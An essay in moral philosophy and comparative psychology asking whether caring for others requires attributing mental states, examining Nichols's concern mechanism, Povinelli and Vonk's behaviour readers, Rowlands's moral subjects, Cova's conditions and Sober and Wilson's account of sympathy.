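# Empathy and Sympathy Without Mindreading: What Moral Concern Requires in Children, Animals and Machines

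## The question and the terms it depends on

To have *moral concern* for someone is to care how things go for them for their own sake, not for some gain or relief of one's own. Philosophers and psychologists have often tied it to *mindreading*, which is attributing mental states such as pain, desires or beliefs to others in order to explain or predict what they do. The question is whether a being must represent others' mental states in order to care about them. The philosopher Susana Monsó argues in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* that it need not, though she calls the opposite view tempting, since it is hard to see how anyone could care about another's pain without knowing that the pain is there. The answer matters because researchers disagree about how much toddlers, dogs and chimpanzees understand of other minds, and similar doubts arise about machines that sort human behaviour.

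Psychologists also call mindreading "theory of mind". Spaulding explains in *What is Mindreading?* that some writers avoid this term because it suggests that people theorise about each other's minds, which is only one account of how mindreading works. On a rival account, people use their own minds as a model.

### A stranger on the pavement

A woman sits on the pavement clutching her ankle. Her face is tight, one shoe is off, and people are walking round her. Very different beings might respond to this sight.

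A *behaviour reader* sorts what it observes into categories and uses them to predict behaviour. It might group a hunched posture, a hand clamped on the ankle and a sharp breath as "injury behaviour", and predict that the injured person will not get up soon and will keep her weight on the other leg if she does. It may do this very well, but it has no concept of pain or any other mental state, and the definition does not require it to feel anything about what it observes.

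Another passer-by's chest tightens at the sight of the woman's distressed face. This is *emotional contagion*, catching another's emotion by perceiving the signs of it, without needing to know whose emotion it is or what caused it. Newborn babies cry when they hear other newborns cry, and Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, takes this as a sign that contagion needs no mindreading, since all sides agree that newborns cannot mindread. Contagion may lead only to *personal distress*, a self-centred unpleasant feeling that another's distress sets off. The passer-by could relieve this feeling by helping the woman or by crossing the road to get away from her.

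Someone who sympathises with her situation is sorry that she is hurt, alone and unable to walk. *Sympathy* is feeling for another being because things are going badly for it, whether or not one shares its feeling. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose 1998 account Nichols discusses, hold that a person's objective circumstances can be enough to arouse sympathy, without any thought about what that person feels. If shock has numbed the woman's ankle and she feels nothing yet, her injury and isolation are still reasons to be sorry for her.

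A passer-by who thinks "that must hurt" is doing a simple kind of mindreading, attributing one kind of mental state on clear evidence. Nichols holds that altruistic motivation needs no more mindreading than this, provided that an emotional system he calls the concern mechanism turns the thought into a motive.

Finally, someone may imagine being her, late for an interview in a city where she knows nobody and mortified by the fuss. *Perspective taking*, a demanding form of mindreading, is imagining oneself in another's position or as having the other's mental states. Nichols reports that the philosopher Alvin Goldman breaks it into steps. The passer-by pretends to have some of the woman's beliefs and desires, lets ordinary psychological processes run on these pretended states, and, if all goes well, ends up with an emotion like hers. Perspective taking can reveal things that merely thinking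 of her pain does not, such as that she would prefer a taxi to having a crowd around her.

*Empathy* is the hardest of these words to define. In its plainest sense, it means feeling an emotion that matches another's because the other feels it. The passer-by who catches the distress and the one who imagines it may therefore both count as empathising. But Monsó quotes a remark that there are probably as many definitions of empathy as people working on the topic. Some writers use the word as a synonym for mindreading. The social psychologist Daniel Batson uses it for feeling *for* a person who suffers, which is closer to sympathy. Monsó's own "minimal moral empathy" starts from contagion and involves no mindreading.

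Contagion and sympathy are weaker than perspective taking only in that they require fewer capacities. The feeling itself may be stronger, and it may do the woman more good. The responses also can't all be ranked in a single order, because a being could be able to classify behaviour but not catch feelings, or the reverse. The order is clearest among the responses that involve mindreading. Taking the woman's perspective requires the ability to represent beliefs and wishes that differ from one's own, but merely thinking that she is in pain does not.

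The question "can it mindread?" is too coarse. According to Lavelle's *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, research from the late 1970s to the mid-2000s dealt almost entirely with the attribution of beliefs, desires and similar states, and gave emotions little attention. In the best-known experiment, children watch a puppet hide some chocolate and leave. Another character moves the chocolate, and the children are asked where the puppet will look for it. Most two- and three-year-olds point to the new place. This wrong answer shows that a child has trouble with false beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the child can attribute pain.

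Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, make a distinction within mindreading that matters more for concern. They distinguish treating an entity as having a mind that works towards goals from crediting it with emotional experience, and they argue that goals alone do not account for moral concern. Someone can understand that the woman is trying to reach her phone without yet seeing that anything is wrong.

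### Noticing trouble, minding it, and judging

In the pavement example, a caring response involves at least three things: detecting that the woman is in trouble, being moved by it, and judging that somebody acted rightly or wrongly. People often speak of these as a single achievement.

A person can detect someone's need with or without attributing a mental state to them. Lavelle contrasts a parent who wants the baby to stop crying with a parent who wants to find out what the baby wants. The first parent may have learned that a certain toy quiets the baby, and can use that knowledge without thinking about the baby's mind. Similarly, a passer-by who knows that people in a certain posture usually need an arm to lean on can offer one without thinking about their minds.

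Neither kind of detection guarantees that the passer-by cares. A pickpocket may recognise that the woman is in pain and take the opportunity to rob her. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, listed the motive to help as a separate component, alongside understanding another's state and sharing it. An argument that mindreading is needed to *recognise* suffering therefore would not show that mindreading also supplies the motive to help. For the same reason, we cannot conclude that a creature cares just from evidence that it recognises suffering.

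Judging is different again, since it needs an act to judge. If the woman tripped over her own shoelace, nobody did wrong, but there is just as much reason to be moved. If a cyclist knocked her down and rode off, someone who reads about it may condemn the cyclist and feel almost nothing for her. Nichols gives separate accounts of altruistic motivation and moral judgement, although he traces both to some of the same psychological mechanisms. Condemning the cyclist may well require more than helping the woman, and it would be a mistake to assume without argument that the requirements for one apply to the other.

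### Patients, subjects and agents

The philosopher Mark Rowlands draws a related distinction between acting from a moral motive and being responsible for what one does. His lecture *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012), which condenses his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, starts with two familiar categories. A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake, so others ought to weigh its interests when their decisions affect it. A *moral agent* is responsible for its motives and actions, so others can fairly praise or blame it. Rowlands adds a third category, the *moral subject*, which is a being that acts, at least sometimes, from moral motives. On his view, all moral agents are moral subjects, but a moral subject need not be a moral agent.

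The woman on the pavement is at least a moral patient. A three-year-old who stops to pat her shoulder may be a moral subject, though no one would blame him if he had walked past. An adult who steps over her is a moral agent and can be blamed for it. Rowlands's example is Grace, an elephant who repeatedly tried to get a dying matriarch from another family back on her feet and, after failing, stayed beside her for an hour. He takes no position on what actually moved Grace and claims only that no logical or conceptual obstacle rules out compassion.

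His argument depends on the difference between having a motive and being responsible for it. Rowlands imagines that his wife, tired of their dirty house, has hypnotised him so that the word "Rosebud" gives him an irresistible desire to mop the floor. That desire, together with his beliefs about which thing is the mop and which is the floor, explains why he mops, but he deserves no credit for it. So someone can be motivated to do something without deserving praise or blame for doing it.

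Most philosophers have thought that *moral* motives are an exception. They argue that a moral motive is one that its owner ought to follow or resist, and that "ought" implies "can". A creature with no control over its motives can do neither, so its motives are not moral. On this view, control comes from scrutiny, which means stepping back and asking whether to act as one feels inclined to. According to Monsó, Rowlands replies that scrutiny does not guarantee control in humans either. Reflection does give humans an understanding of what they are doing, and Rowlands bases responsibility on that understanding.

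Some doubt that the middle category is stable. The dilemma in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* is that if animals do act for moral reasons, we need a further explanation of why they are not responsible, and the fine distinctions this requires may weaken the idea of acting for moral reasons. This is a fair worry about where to draw the line between moral subjects and moral agents. But whether an animal acts for moral reasons and whether it is responsible are still separate questions, even for someone who thinks that no animal has ever had a moral motive. A moral subject also need not be good. Monsó points out that a creature that reliably enjoyed others' distress, and acted to add to it, would qualify too.

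### The logical problem

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk introduced the behaviour reader as a rival to the view that chimpanzees reason about mental states. In a passage that Monsó quotes, *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind* (Povinelli and Vonk 2004) defines it as a psychological system for social cognition that "forms and uses concepts about only 'behaviors'", meaning behaviours that someone could in principle observe.

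*Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) describes a chimpanzee that sees another purse its lips and bristle its hair. The observer can form the abstract category "threat display", predict from past cases that the other will charge or hit, and adjust its own behaviour. This is more than a set of reflexes, but the observer has no concept of anger or of an intention to attack.

It is hard to tell such an animal from a mindreader. Povinelli and Vonk discuss experiments in which Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter put food into one of two cups. The subordinate got a head start. It often went for the food if it alone had watched the hiding, and was less likely to if the dominant had watched as well. The natural reading is that the subordinate reasons that the dominant saw the food and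 so knows where it is, but it could equally reason that the dominant was facing the food when it went in, and that animals that have faced food go after it. The experimenters tried a control in which one dominant watched and a different one then appeared at the door. The same alternative fits here, because the subordinate could reason that the dominant that faced the food will probably go for it and the other probably won't.

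The philosopher Robert Lurz, quoted in *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, says that every mindreading hypothesis about an animal has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis".

1. Nobody observes another's mental states directly.
2. An animal that attributes a mental state must therefore do so on the strength of something observable in the other's behaviour or surroundings.
3. Take any hypothesis on which the animal goes from such a cue to a mental state, and from the mental state to a prediction. Delete the mental state, and let the animal go straight from the cue to the prediction.
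4. The shortened hypothesis predicts the same result in the experiment, so the result cannot show which hypothesis is true.
5. The shortened hypothesis is also simpler, so it is the one to prefer.

The last step, step 5, is a separate argument that appeals to simplicity. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, the mindreading hypothesis puts both beliefs about behaviour and beliefs about a mind between the dominant's behaviour and the subordinate's response, while the rival hypothesis needs only the beliefs about behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk allow that mental states could give the more economical account of some imaginable body of data, but they deny that the chimpanzee data are like that. A reader who distrusts simplicity as a guide to animal minds can reject step 5 but still has to answer step 4.

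Povinelli and Vonk argue that more controls of the same type will not help, because each brings its own observable cue. They propose a different test. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one she can see through. She then meets people wearing such buckets, and the experimenters record whom she begs from. She has never watched anyone behave in either bucket, so a preference for the person in the blue one would suggest that she draws on her own experience of seeing. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, objects that this test is open to the same criticism as the experiments it was meant to replace, and recommends testing whether chimpanzees look for explanations of odd behaviour.

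If the argument fully succeeds, the experiments so far provide no evidence that animals mindread. It would not follow that animals cannot mindread, because a test that both a mindreader and a behaviour reader would pass gives no evidence against either. Monsó distinguishes these conclusions and notes that Povinelli and his colleagues sometimes assert the stronger one, that animals cannot mindread, although it does not follow from their premises. Even the weaker conclusion is contested. Vonk (2020) reported that the field had moved on from the evenly balanced debates of the early 2000s and that the species under discussion now included corvids and canids, though some researchers remained sceptical. Looking back after twenty years, Povinelli had grown less hopeful that experiments could reveal higher-order thinking in animals at all.

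If caring requires mindreading, we cannot establish that chimpanzees care until this dispute is settled. Monsó avoids the dispute by granting, for the sake of argument, that no animal ever thinks of another as being in pain, which the sceptics have not shown, and asking whether such an animal could still care.

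## The view that moral concern requires understanding another's mind

Monsó writes in *Morality without mindreading* that many philosophers and psychologists find it obvious that a creature with no idea of others' interests or mental lives could not be moral. Ants help show why this view is attractive. Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) found that ants reliably free other ants caught in a snare. The trapped ant benefits, but its rescuer is probably just responding to a chemical signal, and few people would say that the rescuer cares. Caring seems to involve something in the helper's psychology that the ant lacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) proposed that a helper intends to benefit another only if it acts on an internal representation of the other's wellbeing. The reasoning is that a helper cannot aim at another's good without some idea of what that good is. If that good depends largely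 on how the other feels, the helper needs some idea of those feelings.

People who accept this reasoning disagree about how much of the other's mind a helper must understand. On the strong version, concern comes from perspective taking. Nichols defends a weaker version, on which the helper needs only to think that someone is in distress.

### Concern through perspective taking

Jean Piaget, in his 1932 work on moral development, gave great weight to children's perspective taking, the ability to imagine having another's mental states. Lawrence Kohlberg, known for his theory of the stages of moral development, followed him. Nichols reports that researchers in this tradition thought children needed perspective taking for much of moral life, from reasoning about right and wrong to helping others. Their main argument about moral reasoning was that it improves as perspective taking does. Even if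 that is true, it doesn't show that a child must take another's perspective in order to care. The influence may also run the other way, since Kurdek (1980) was surprised to find that early moral judgement seemed to lead to later perspective taking.

In *Empathy, Mind, and Morals*, Alvin Goldman considers simulation as an explanation of how people understand each other, an alternative to the idea that they apply a theory. People who simulate try to reproduce another person's mental states in their own minds, as the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* explains.

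Simulation would explain how the passer-by who pretends to have the injured woman's beliefs and desires comes to feel something like her distress, but it doesn't yet explain why he helps her. Goldman holds that empathy is one of the main things that dispose people to altruism, and Nichols explains how this would work. The passer-by finds his simulated distress unpleasant and wants it to stop, so he tries to remove its source, the woman's trouble.

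This last step is the weakest. If imagining the woman's distress is unpleasant, the passer-by could stop imagining it. Perspective taking explains how he knows what she feels and why knowing it is uncomfortable, but something else has to explain why he attends to her trouble and not just to his own discomfort.

Daniel Batson, by contrast, uses "empathy" to mean a feeling *for* the person in need, so the passer-by need not feel a copy of the woman's distress. Batson thinks this feeling arises only if the passer-by perceives that she is in need and adopts her perspective, which means imagining how her situation affects her. The feeling then motivates him to help. This account makes it easier to see why he attends to her and not to himself, but it leaves open why imagination should be the only way to arouse a feeling directed at her.

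The philosopher Lawrence Blum set a slightly different requirement in 1994. Nichols reads him as holding that a child who responds to another child must understand the other's state and also that the other could feel differently from her in the same situation. Blum thought it too self-centred to suppose that children always work out others' feelings from their own. A child who could only do that would never understand a feeling she had not had herself. He did not say how children come to understand others in this fuller way.

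Persson and Savulescu (2017) defend perspective taking in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. They reply to Jesse Prinz and Paul Bloom, who doubt empathy's moral importance, and concede that people empathise more readily with those near them and cannot empathise with large numbers. But they define empathy as imagining what others feel, which people can do deliberately. Someone who notices that she feels nothing for the victims of a distant flood can decide to imagine what they are going through, and Persson and Savulescu hold that this will motivate concern for them. If they are right, perspective taking can extend and correct people's concern. This wouldn't establish the strong version of the view, that nobody can be concerned for others without perspective taking.

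The strong version would also exclude many creatures. Preston and de Waal note that researchers have reserved "cognitive empathy", the kind that involves perspective taking, for individuals who pass the traditional tests of it, usually humans over the age of two and sometimes apes. If concern depended on this ability, a one-year-old who tried to comfort a crying friend would not be showing concern, and neither would a dog.

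### Nichols's core cases

Nichols thinks that anyone who wants to know which psychological mechanisms produce altruism should begin with things people have really done, rather than the invented examples philosophers often use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* explains that people usually call behaviour altruistic when its motive is to benefit someone else for that person's sake, which is the sense that interests Nichols. People sometimes also use the word for any behaviour that benefits others, such as a mother bear's defence of her cubs.

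He takes his examples of children from Blum. Sarah, aged 12 months, fetched a cup for a friend who was crying. Michael, at 15 months, brought a crying friend his teddy bear and security blanket. A two-year-old who had accidentally hurt another child looked concerned when the child began to cry, and offered him a toy.

Nichols takes his examples of adults from social psychology. The field's best-known work on helping, by Latané and Darley (1968), found that people are fairly unlikely to help when many others are standing by, which has given many readers a low opinion of human altruism. Nichols points out that people behave differently when the distress is unmistakable and there are no bystanders. In an experiment by Clark and Word (1974), each participant left after a task and passed a room where a man working with the experimenters cried out in pain and pretended to lose consciousness, apparently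 shocked by an electronic probe. Every participant offered help when he was lying clear of the equipment, and over 90% did when he was still touching it and a helper might also get a shock.

Nichols admits that this is a short list. It leaves out generosity to people who are not in need, which he thinks can also be altruistic. He chose these cases because comforting appears early in life and helping people in distress is common among adults. He would also prefer one explanation for both children and adults, though he allows that there might be two separate systems.

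Nichols's argument depends heavily on including the toddlers. If their comforting has the same kind of motive as adult helping, then altruism can't require any ability that toddlers lack. Someone who favours perspective taking could reply that the toddlers' behaviour merely resembles altruism. Nichols answers that this reply would need an argument, since the evidence suggests that toddlers' concern develops continuously into the concern of older children and adults. It is reasonable to place the burden of proof on the defender of perspective taking. Still, observers only saw Sarah fetch a cup, and it is an interpretation, though the natural one, that she did so for her friend's sake.

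### Too much to ask of a toddler

The main evidence against the strong version is that children begin to comfort others early in their second year but fail the false-belief tests that Nichols cites until about the age of four. They start to pretend at around 18 months, but Nichols thinks they cannot use their imagination to understand other minds until much later. Goldman's procedure requires a helper to work out what the other person believes and wants, and then to pretend to believe and want it too. It seems unlikely that Michael was doing this at 15 months.

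The argument is less effective against Batson. Imagining how a situation affects someone does not obviously require thinking about false beliefs, and a child might manage a simple version of it long before passing the test with the chocolate. Some researchers also dispute that toddlers are such poor mindreaders. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, describe a literature in which researchers take helping and comforting in the second year of life as evidence of complex mindreading as well as altruism. If that interpretation is right, the behaviour Nichols uses to show that altruism needs little mindreading would instead show that toddlers are capable of complex mindreading.

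Nichols also cites autism and psychopathy as evidence that either perspective taking or altruistic motivation can be impaired without the other. He finds only one systematic argument for the strong version, based on Batson's experiments, and it doesn't persuade him. Batson found that people told to imagine a sufferer's feelings were more likely to help, even when they could easily leave. But the instruction also makes people think more about the sufferer's distress, so we would expect the same result if the thought of distress motivated them.

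Nichols thinks the evidence cannot rule out an intermediate view. By the time toddlers comfort others, they can probably attribute desires that they do not share, so one could hold that altruism requires the helper to know that others may want different things, but requires no further understanding of their minds. Blum may have had something close to this in mind.

Nichols sees no reason to add the requirement. He suspects that people who do so are confusing different ways of being egocentric:

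- *Psychological egoism* is the theory that all of a person's basic motives come from that person's own feelings. It may be false, but Nichols regards it as a question about how minds in general work, with no special bearing on morality.
- *Ethical egocentrism* is caring about others' needs only as a means to one's own benefit. An ethically egocentric person who helps has first worked out that helping will pay.
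- *Mindreading egocentrism* is failing to grasp that other people's tastes, opinions and feelings differ from one's own.

Suppose Michael believes that whatever comforts him will comfort everyone. This makes him egocentric as a mindreader, and he will sometimes bring the wrong thing, but he has not calculated that he will gain by giving up his bear. A skilled confidence trickster knows exactly how his victim's wishes differ from his own but doesn't care whether she gets what she wants. Only ethical egocentrism, the trickster's kind, counts against altruism, and a toddler can be free of it while knowing very little about other minds.

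This seems right, and it also explains why perspective taking, which makes people better at helping, can look more essential to moral concern than it is. The passer-by who understands that the injured woman would hate a crowd will help her more than one who calls everybody over. But both may have an equally strong wish to help, and the dispute is about where that wish comes from.

### The concern mechanism

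Nichols (2001), in *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation*, rejects both the claim that altruism needs no mindreading and the claim that it needs a sophisticated kind. He proposes instead that it depends on a basic emotional system, the concern mechanism, which works in three steps:

1. The helper attributes distress to someone. A participant in the 1974 experiment, for instance, thinks that the man on the floor is in pain. Nichols concentrates on distress for simplicity and allows that attributing grief, fear or sorrow might work as well.
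2. The concern mechanism takes this attribution as its input and produces an emotional response.
3. The emotional response motivates the helper to do something about the other's distress.

He calls the mindreading "minimal" because only the first step involves any, and that step requires very little. Sarah has to think that her friend is upset, but she doesn't need to know why, imagine how the friend feels, or realise that the friend might want something she wouldn't.

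Nichols requires some mindreading because merely catching the man's distress would not explain why almost everyone stayed to help. Participants could have got rid of that distress by walking away. Nichols infers that their motive must have had what the published article calls an "enduring internal cause", a phrase Monsó quotes. The thought that a man is lying hurt in the next room can be such a cause, because it persists when one can no longer hear him.

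In the published article, Nichols argues that people are moved to help by the belief that someone is really suffering, so a lasting memory of the man's cry would not be enough without any thought about pain. His reason is that when people know the signs of distress are merely superficial, they may still catch the feeling, but they lose the motive to help. An audience may weep at an actor's sobs, for example, without trying to comfort him.

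Monsó replies that only a mindreader could know that signs of distress are superficial, because knowing this means distinguishing them from signs of real distress. A creature that has never made the distinction can't dismiss another's cries as empty, so the knowledge that weakens the human motive to help could never weaken the creature's. The reply is a good one, because Nichols's argument shows only that *our* willingness to help depends on what we believe about the other's mind, not that a creature without such beliefs would lack it.

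Nichols leaves open what the emotional response in the second step is like. It might be a distinct emotion of sympathy or concern that doesn't resemble what the sufferer feels. Nichols finds some support for this in work by Eisenberg and Fabes (1990), who showed preschoolers a film about injured children in hospital. The preschoolers could then play with attractive toys or pack crayons for the children in hospital. Those whose hearts slowed, which the researchers took as a sign of sympathy, tended to help more. Boys whose faces showed concern also tended to help more, but this link was much less clear among girls. The children's reports of their own feelings were unrelated to how much they helped.

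The response might instead be a kind of shared distress, in which the thought of someone's sorrow makes one sad. In a 1989 study by Eisenberg and colleagues, adults' sad expressions predicted helping better than their sympathetic ones did. Nichols thinks the evidence doesn't settle the matter and that both responses may occur. He is more doubtful that people could go straight from attributing distress to wanting to help, with no emotion in between. Standard psychological models of motivation give emotion the central role, and children and adults tend to help more when they show an emotional response.

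People do not seem to choose whether to feel concern. Nichols gives the example of a father whose daughter is having an injection. The father may think it would be better to feel no concern, because seeing it will make her more anxious, but be unable to suppress it. Nichols admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal. If he is right, concern does not depend on deciding that the other person's distress deserves a response.

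Nichols suggests that if altruism in humans requires so little mindreading, some animals may help each other through a similar mechanism, which may be much older than the human ability to understand minds. He cites some evidence that chimpanzees attribute goals and that monkeys are sensitive to each other's distress signals. But attributing a goal is different from attributing distress, and a monkey can respond to another's grimace without thinking that the other feels anything. Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem applies to distress as much as to seeing and knowing, since an animal that predicts what others will do from their cries will behave much like one that thinks they are suffering. Monsó worries that Nichols, who accepts that animals may be moral, has therefore made their morality depend on a dispute over whether they can read minds, which the skeptics are winning.

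### Blum's criticisms

Nichols developed his account further in the book *Sentimental Rules* (2004). In a review, Neil Sinclair describes the book as a defence of a broadly Humean view of the psychology behind moral judgement, in which emotion is central. Blum, whose examples of toddlers had given Nichols his starting point, criticised the book in *Empathy and Moral Psychology* (2011). He agrees with Nichols that morality requires the ability to respond emotionally to others, but thinks Nichols has too thin an idea of the relevant emotions.

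In Blum's view, Nichols treats compassion, sympathy and concern as brief feelings with no essential connection to what they are about, to how a person perceives and understands a situation, or to how the person expresses them. In the concern mechanism, an attribution of distress produces a feeling, which it is natural to picture as a pang. But when the passer-by feels sorry for the woman on the pavement, he has more than a pang caused by the thought of her. His feeling is about her and involves seeing her situation as bad, and it may show in his voice when he speaks to her.

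Blum also argues that Nichols overlooks the moral difference between responses directed at the other person and responses directed at oneself, such as personal distress. He holds that only responses directed at the other person have moral value. This is a serious problem for the idea that the concern mechanism might produce shared distress. Suppose two people hear that a neighbour is in great pain. One is sorry for him. The other is upset, can't stop thinking about it, and wishes she had never heard. She might help the neighbour, but she would be just as content to forget about him. Both people have attributed distress to him, and in both the attribution has produced an unpleasant emotion that continues when he is out of sight. Nichols's appeal to a lasting internal cause therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

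Nichols could avoid this by saying that the mechanism produces only sympathy, a feeling for the other person. The evidence he cites doesn't require that conclusion, and he would still have to explain what directs the feeling at the sufferer. More broadly, Blum also thinks that Nichols fails to ground moral judgement in emotion and misuses some of the experimental findings, perhaps because Nichols puts too little trust in philosophy's own methods.

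Blum's criticism challenges the idea that attributing distress and then feeling bad is *enough* for moral concern. It does not support the view that concern needs no mindreading. If anything, Blum requires more of the creature that cares, because he ties emotion more closely to perception and understanding. Whether attributing distress is *necessary* is a separate question. Another philosopher, Florian Cova, has given a different reason for thinking that some mindreading is necessary.

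### Cova's two conditions for caring

Cova (2013), in *Two Kinds of Moral Competence*, distinguishes being a moral agent, who is responsible for what he does, from being a moral judge, who can form judgements about right and wrong. He thinks that humans are very probably the only moral judges, but that some animals may be moral agents, because an agent can act for morally good reasons without judging that the action is right. In his view, someone who helps another acts for good reasons if he actually cares about the person he is helping. As Monsó sets out his account, caring has two conditions:

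- **Understanding.** The helper must be able to understand that the other has interests.
- **Valuing.** The helper must attach positive value to the protection and promotion of those interests for their own sake, and not as a means to something else.

Cova says the understanding condition requires "a bit of theory of mind". Unlike Nichols's account, his does not require any particular emotion. In a note to *Two Kinds of Moral Competence*, he says that empathy makes people care about others' interests, but that other emotions, or thought, might also do so. The valuing condition also rules out Blum's self-centred onlooker, who wants only to stop feeling upset and so does not value the neighbour's interests for their own sake.

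Monsó thinks that the valuing condition defeats Cova's purpose, which was to show that a creature can act morally without being able to make moral judgements. She argues that attaching positive value to something seems to be the same as judging, consciously or not, that it is good. If so, a creature that cannot make moral judgements cannot meet the condition.

Cova has a possible answer in his abstract, which says that a moral agent need only be able to be *motivated* by the fact that others have interests. A creature can be motivated by something without judging it to be good. A thirsty dog, for example, wants water but presumably has no opinion about its value. If "valuing" another's interests means wanting them to go well, and not only because of some further benefit, then it need not involve moral judgement. Monsó's objection is therefore stronger against Cova's wording of the condition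 than against the idea behind it. Her own solution is similar, since she replaces the valuing with an emotion that moves the creature to help.

Monsó also doubts that Cova has separated responsibility from moral judgement. Cova's example is Jack, who has had a bad day and smashes the window of a parked car without stopping to ask whether it is wrong. Cova finds it very odd to say that Jack isn't responsible, and he cites an experiment by Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) in which many participants blamed him. Monsó answers that Jack *can* tell right from wrong, and that we blame him partly because he failed to use this ability. If a severe disability kept him from understanding that smashing the window was wrong, it would be just as odd to hold him responsible. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because participants would naturally assume that Jack was an ordinary adult. Monsó thinks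 Cova would do better to say that creatures without moral judgement can be moral subjects in Rowlands's sense, which would let him credit them with good motives without holding them responsible.

These objections do not challenge the understanding condition, which is what makes Cova a defender of mindreading. But understanding another's interests may not mean understanding its mind, because interests and mental states are different. The woman on the pavement has an interest in getting her ankle treated even when shock has numbed it. Someone might understand that things are going badly for her, and want them to go better for her sake, without having any view about what is in her mind.

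## The view that sympathy with a person's situation is enough

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Sober and the biologist Wilson argue that a person's circumstances alone can arouse sympathy. They define empathy as sharing another's emotion and believing that the other has it. This is narrower than the plain sense of the word, which requires no such belief. They call empathic people "psychologists" because such people have beliefs about others' mental states. A sympathetic person needn't be a psychologist. "You can sympathize with someone just by being moved by their objective situation," they write, in a passage that Nichols quotes.

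### Walter and Wendy

In their main example, Walter discovers that Wendy's husband is sleeping with other women. Walter feels sorry for her. Wendy doesn't know about the affairs, so she feels no hurt or betrayal that Walter could share.

Nichols replies that Walter may be imagining how Wendy would feel if she found out, in which case he is empathising with a feeling she might have later. Sober and Wilson anticipated this reply. They accept that Walter may be imagining the discovery, but insist that he and Wendy still do not feel the same thing. They are right, and the example shows that sympathy need not match any emotion the other person actually has, though it doesn't show that Walter could sympathise without having beliefs about her mind.

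The example is awkward for their purpose because deception depends partly on what the deceived person believes. Wendy's trouble is that she thinks her husband is faithful and he isn't. Walter can't understand this without attributing a false belief to her, which is more mindreading than Nichols requires of anyone. A three-year-old who fails the hidden-chocolate test would probably miss what is wrong in Wendy's life.

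A better example for Sober and Wilson would be a harm that can be described without mentioning anyone's mind. Suppose a man is asleep in a room that is filling with smoke, and a neighbour who sees the smoke through the window is alarmed for him. Her alarm seems unlikely to depend on imagining how frightened he would be if he woke, since the danger is greatest if he never wakes or feels anything.

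Philosophers who define sympathy often leave the other's feelings out of the definition too. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2023) collects several examples. For Heidi Maibom, one person sympathises with another when she feels sad for him because she believes or perceives that something bad has happened to him, or happy for him because of something good. For Stephen Darwall, sympathy is a response to an apparent threat or obstacle to a person's good, is directed at that person, and involves concern for him for his own sake. Malbois adds a case in which sympathy and empathy lead to different feelings. A friend is thrilled that she is about to go wingsuit flying. Someone who empathises with her may feel the thrill, while someone who sympathises may worry because the flight looks dangerous.

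### Whether such sympathy occurs without mindreading

Defining sympathy without mindreading doesn't show that anyone sympathises without it, and Nichols sees no reason to believe that anyone does. Children first show characteristic signs of sympathy after their first birthday, when they probably already have some rudimentary mindreading skills. Sympathy may therefore exist only in creatures that can mindread, and may depend on that ability. Even if sympathy can exist without mindreading, he adds, Sober and Wilson have not shown that this kind of sympathy explains why toddlers comfort others or why adults readily help a man who seems to have had an electric shock.

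The neighbour who sees the smoke makes it plausible that a person can sympathise on a particular occasion without thinking about the other's mind. Sober and Wilson's wording, that one "need not consider" the other's subjective state, commits them to little more than that. A stronger claim is that a creature *unable* to think about minds could sympathise. Ordinary adults can't provide evidence for this, because the neighbour may know which situations are bad for people only because she learned, years ago, which ones hurt or frighten them.

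Nichols's evidence against the bolder claim is also weak. Two abilities can appear in the same year of life without one depending on the other. And if the one-year-old's rudimentary skills amount to seeing what people are trying to do, they may not include the attribution of distress that his account requires. A creature that clearly sympathises and clearly cannot mindread would settle the matter, but Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem makes such a creature hard to identify.

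Nichols also considers reading Sober and Wilson as making a conceptual point, since they say only that their *definition* of sympathy does not require people to be psychologists. He objects that they would then tell us nothing about the mechanisms that produce altruism. He is right, and this matters for Sober and Wilson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists them among the many authors who treat egoism and altruism as descriptions of human psychology, and such descriptions need evidence. But the conceptual point is still relevant to anyone who says, as Cova does, that a creature *must* have some theory of mind to care.

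### Nichols's aliens

Nichols also objects that sympathy without mindreading, even if it existed, wouldn't produce real altruism. He compares it with helping for show. If John saves a drowning child to impress the people on the bank, the child benefits, but John isn't acting for the child's sake.

Nichols then asks us to imagine aliens who land on Earth and do not think humans have mental states. Human cries and moans still give the aliens a bad feeling, which he says is analogous to Sober and Wilson's sympathy. This feeling might lead them to do things that help us. Nichols finds it hard to call their help altruistic if they don't recognise that we have minds.

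The analogy is not very close, because Sober and Wilson's sympathiser responds to someone's situation, whereas these aliens respond to noises. Nothing in Nichols's description suggests that they would feel anything if a man lay silently under a fallen beam. They are more like people who catch distress from others' cries than like the neighbour who sees the smoke.

Nichols also doesn't say what the aliens are trying to achieve. If they only want the noise to stop, earplugs would suit them just as well. Their help would then be no more altruistic than John's, but that would be because they want something for themselves, whether or not they attribute minds to us. Suppose instead that an alien has no idea that the silent man under the beam feels pain, but is sorry to see him there. It lifts the beam, comes back the next day to look at his leg, and would not take a pill that made it stop minding.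 It is much less obvious that this alien's help isn't altruistic, and Nichols gives no argument that it isn't, only the intuition about the original case.

Malbois describes this difference by distinguishing the *object* of an emotion, which is what the emotion is about, from its *focus*, which is whoever or whatever the person cares about that makes sense of the emotion. She imagines looking after a nephew who is riding a tricycle fast around the living room, and being afraid that he will crash into a console with a ceramic statue on it. The object of her fear is the crash, but its focus might be the boy, the statue, or herself, because her sister will be angry. What she grabs will depend on whom or what she is afraid for. On her account, sympathy covers every emotion that has another person as its focus. This partly explains what directs a feeling at the sufferer, which Blum thought Nichols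 had left unexplained. When the alien comes back to look at the leg, the focus of its emotion is the man, whereas the alien that wants quiet is concerned for itself.

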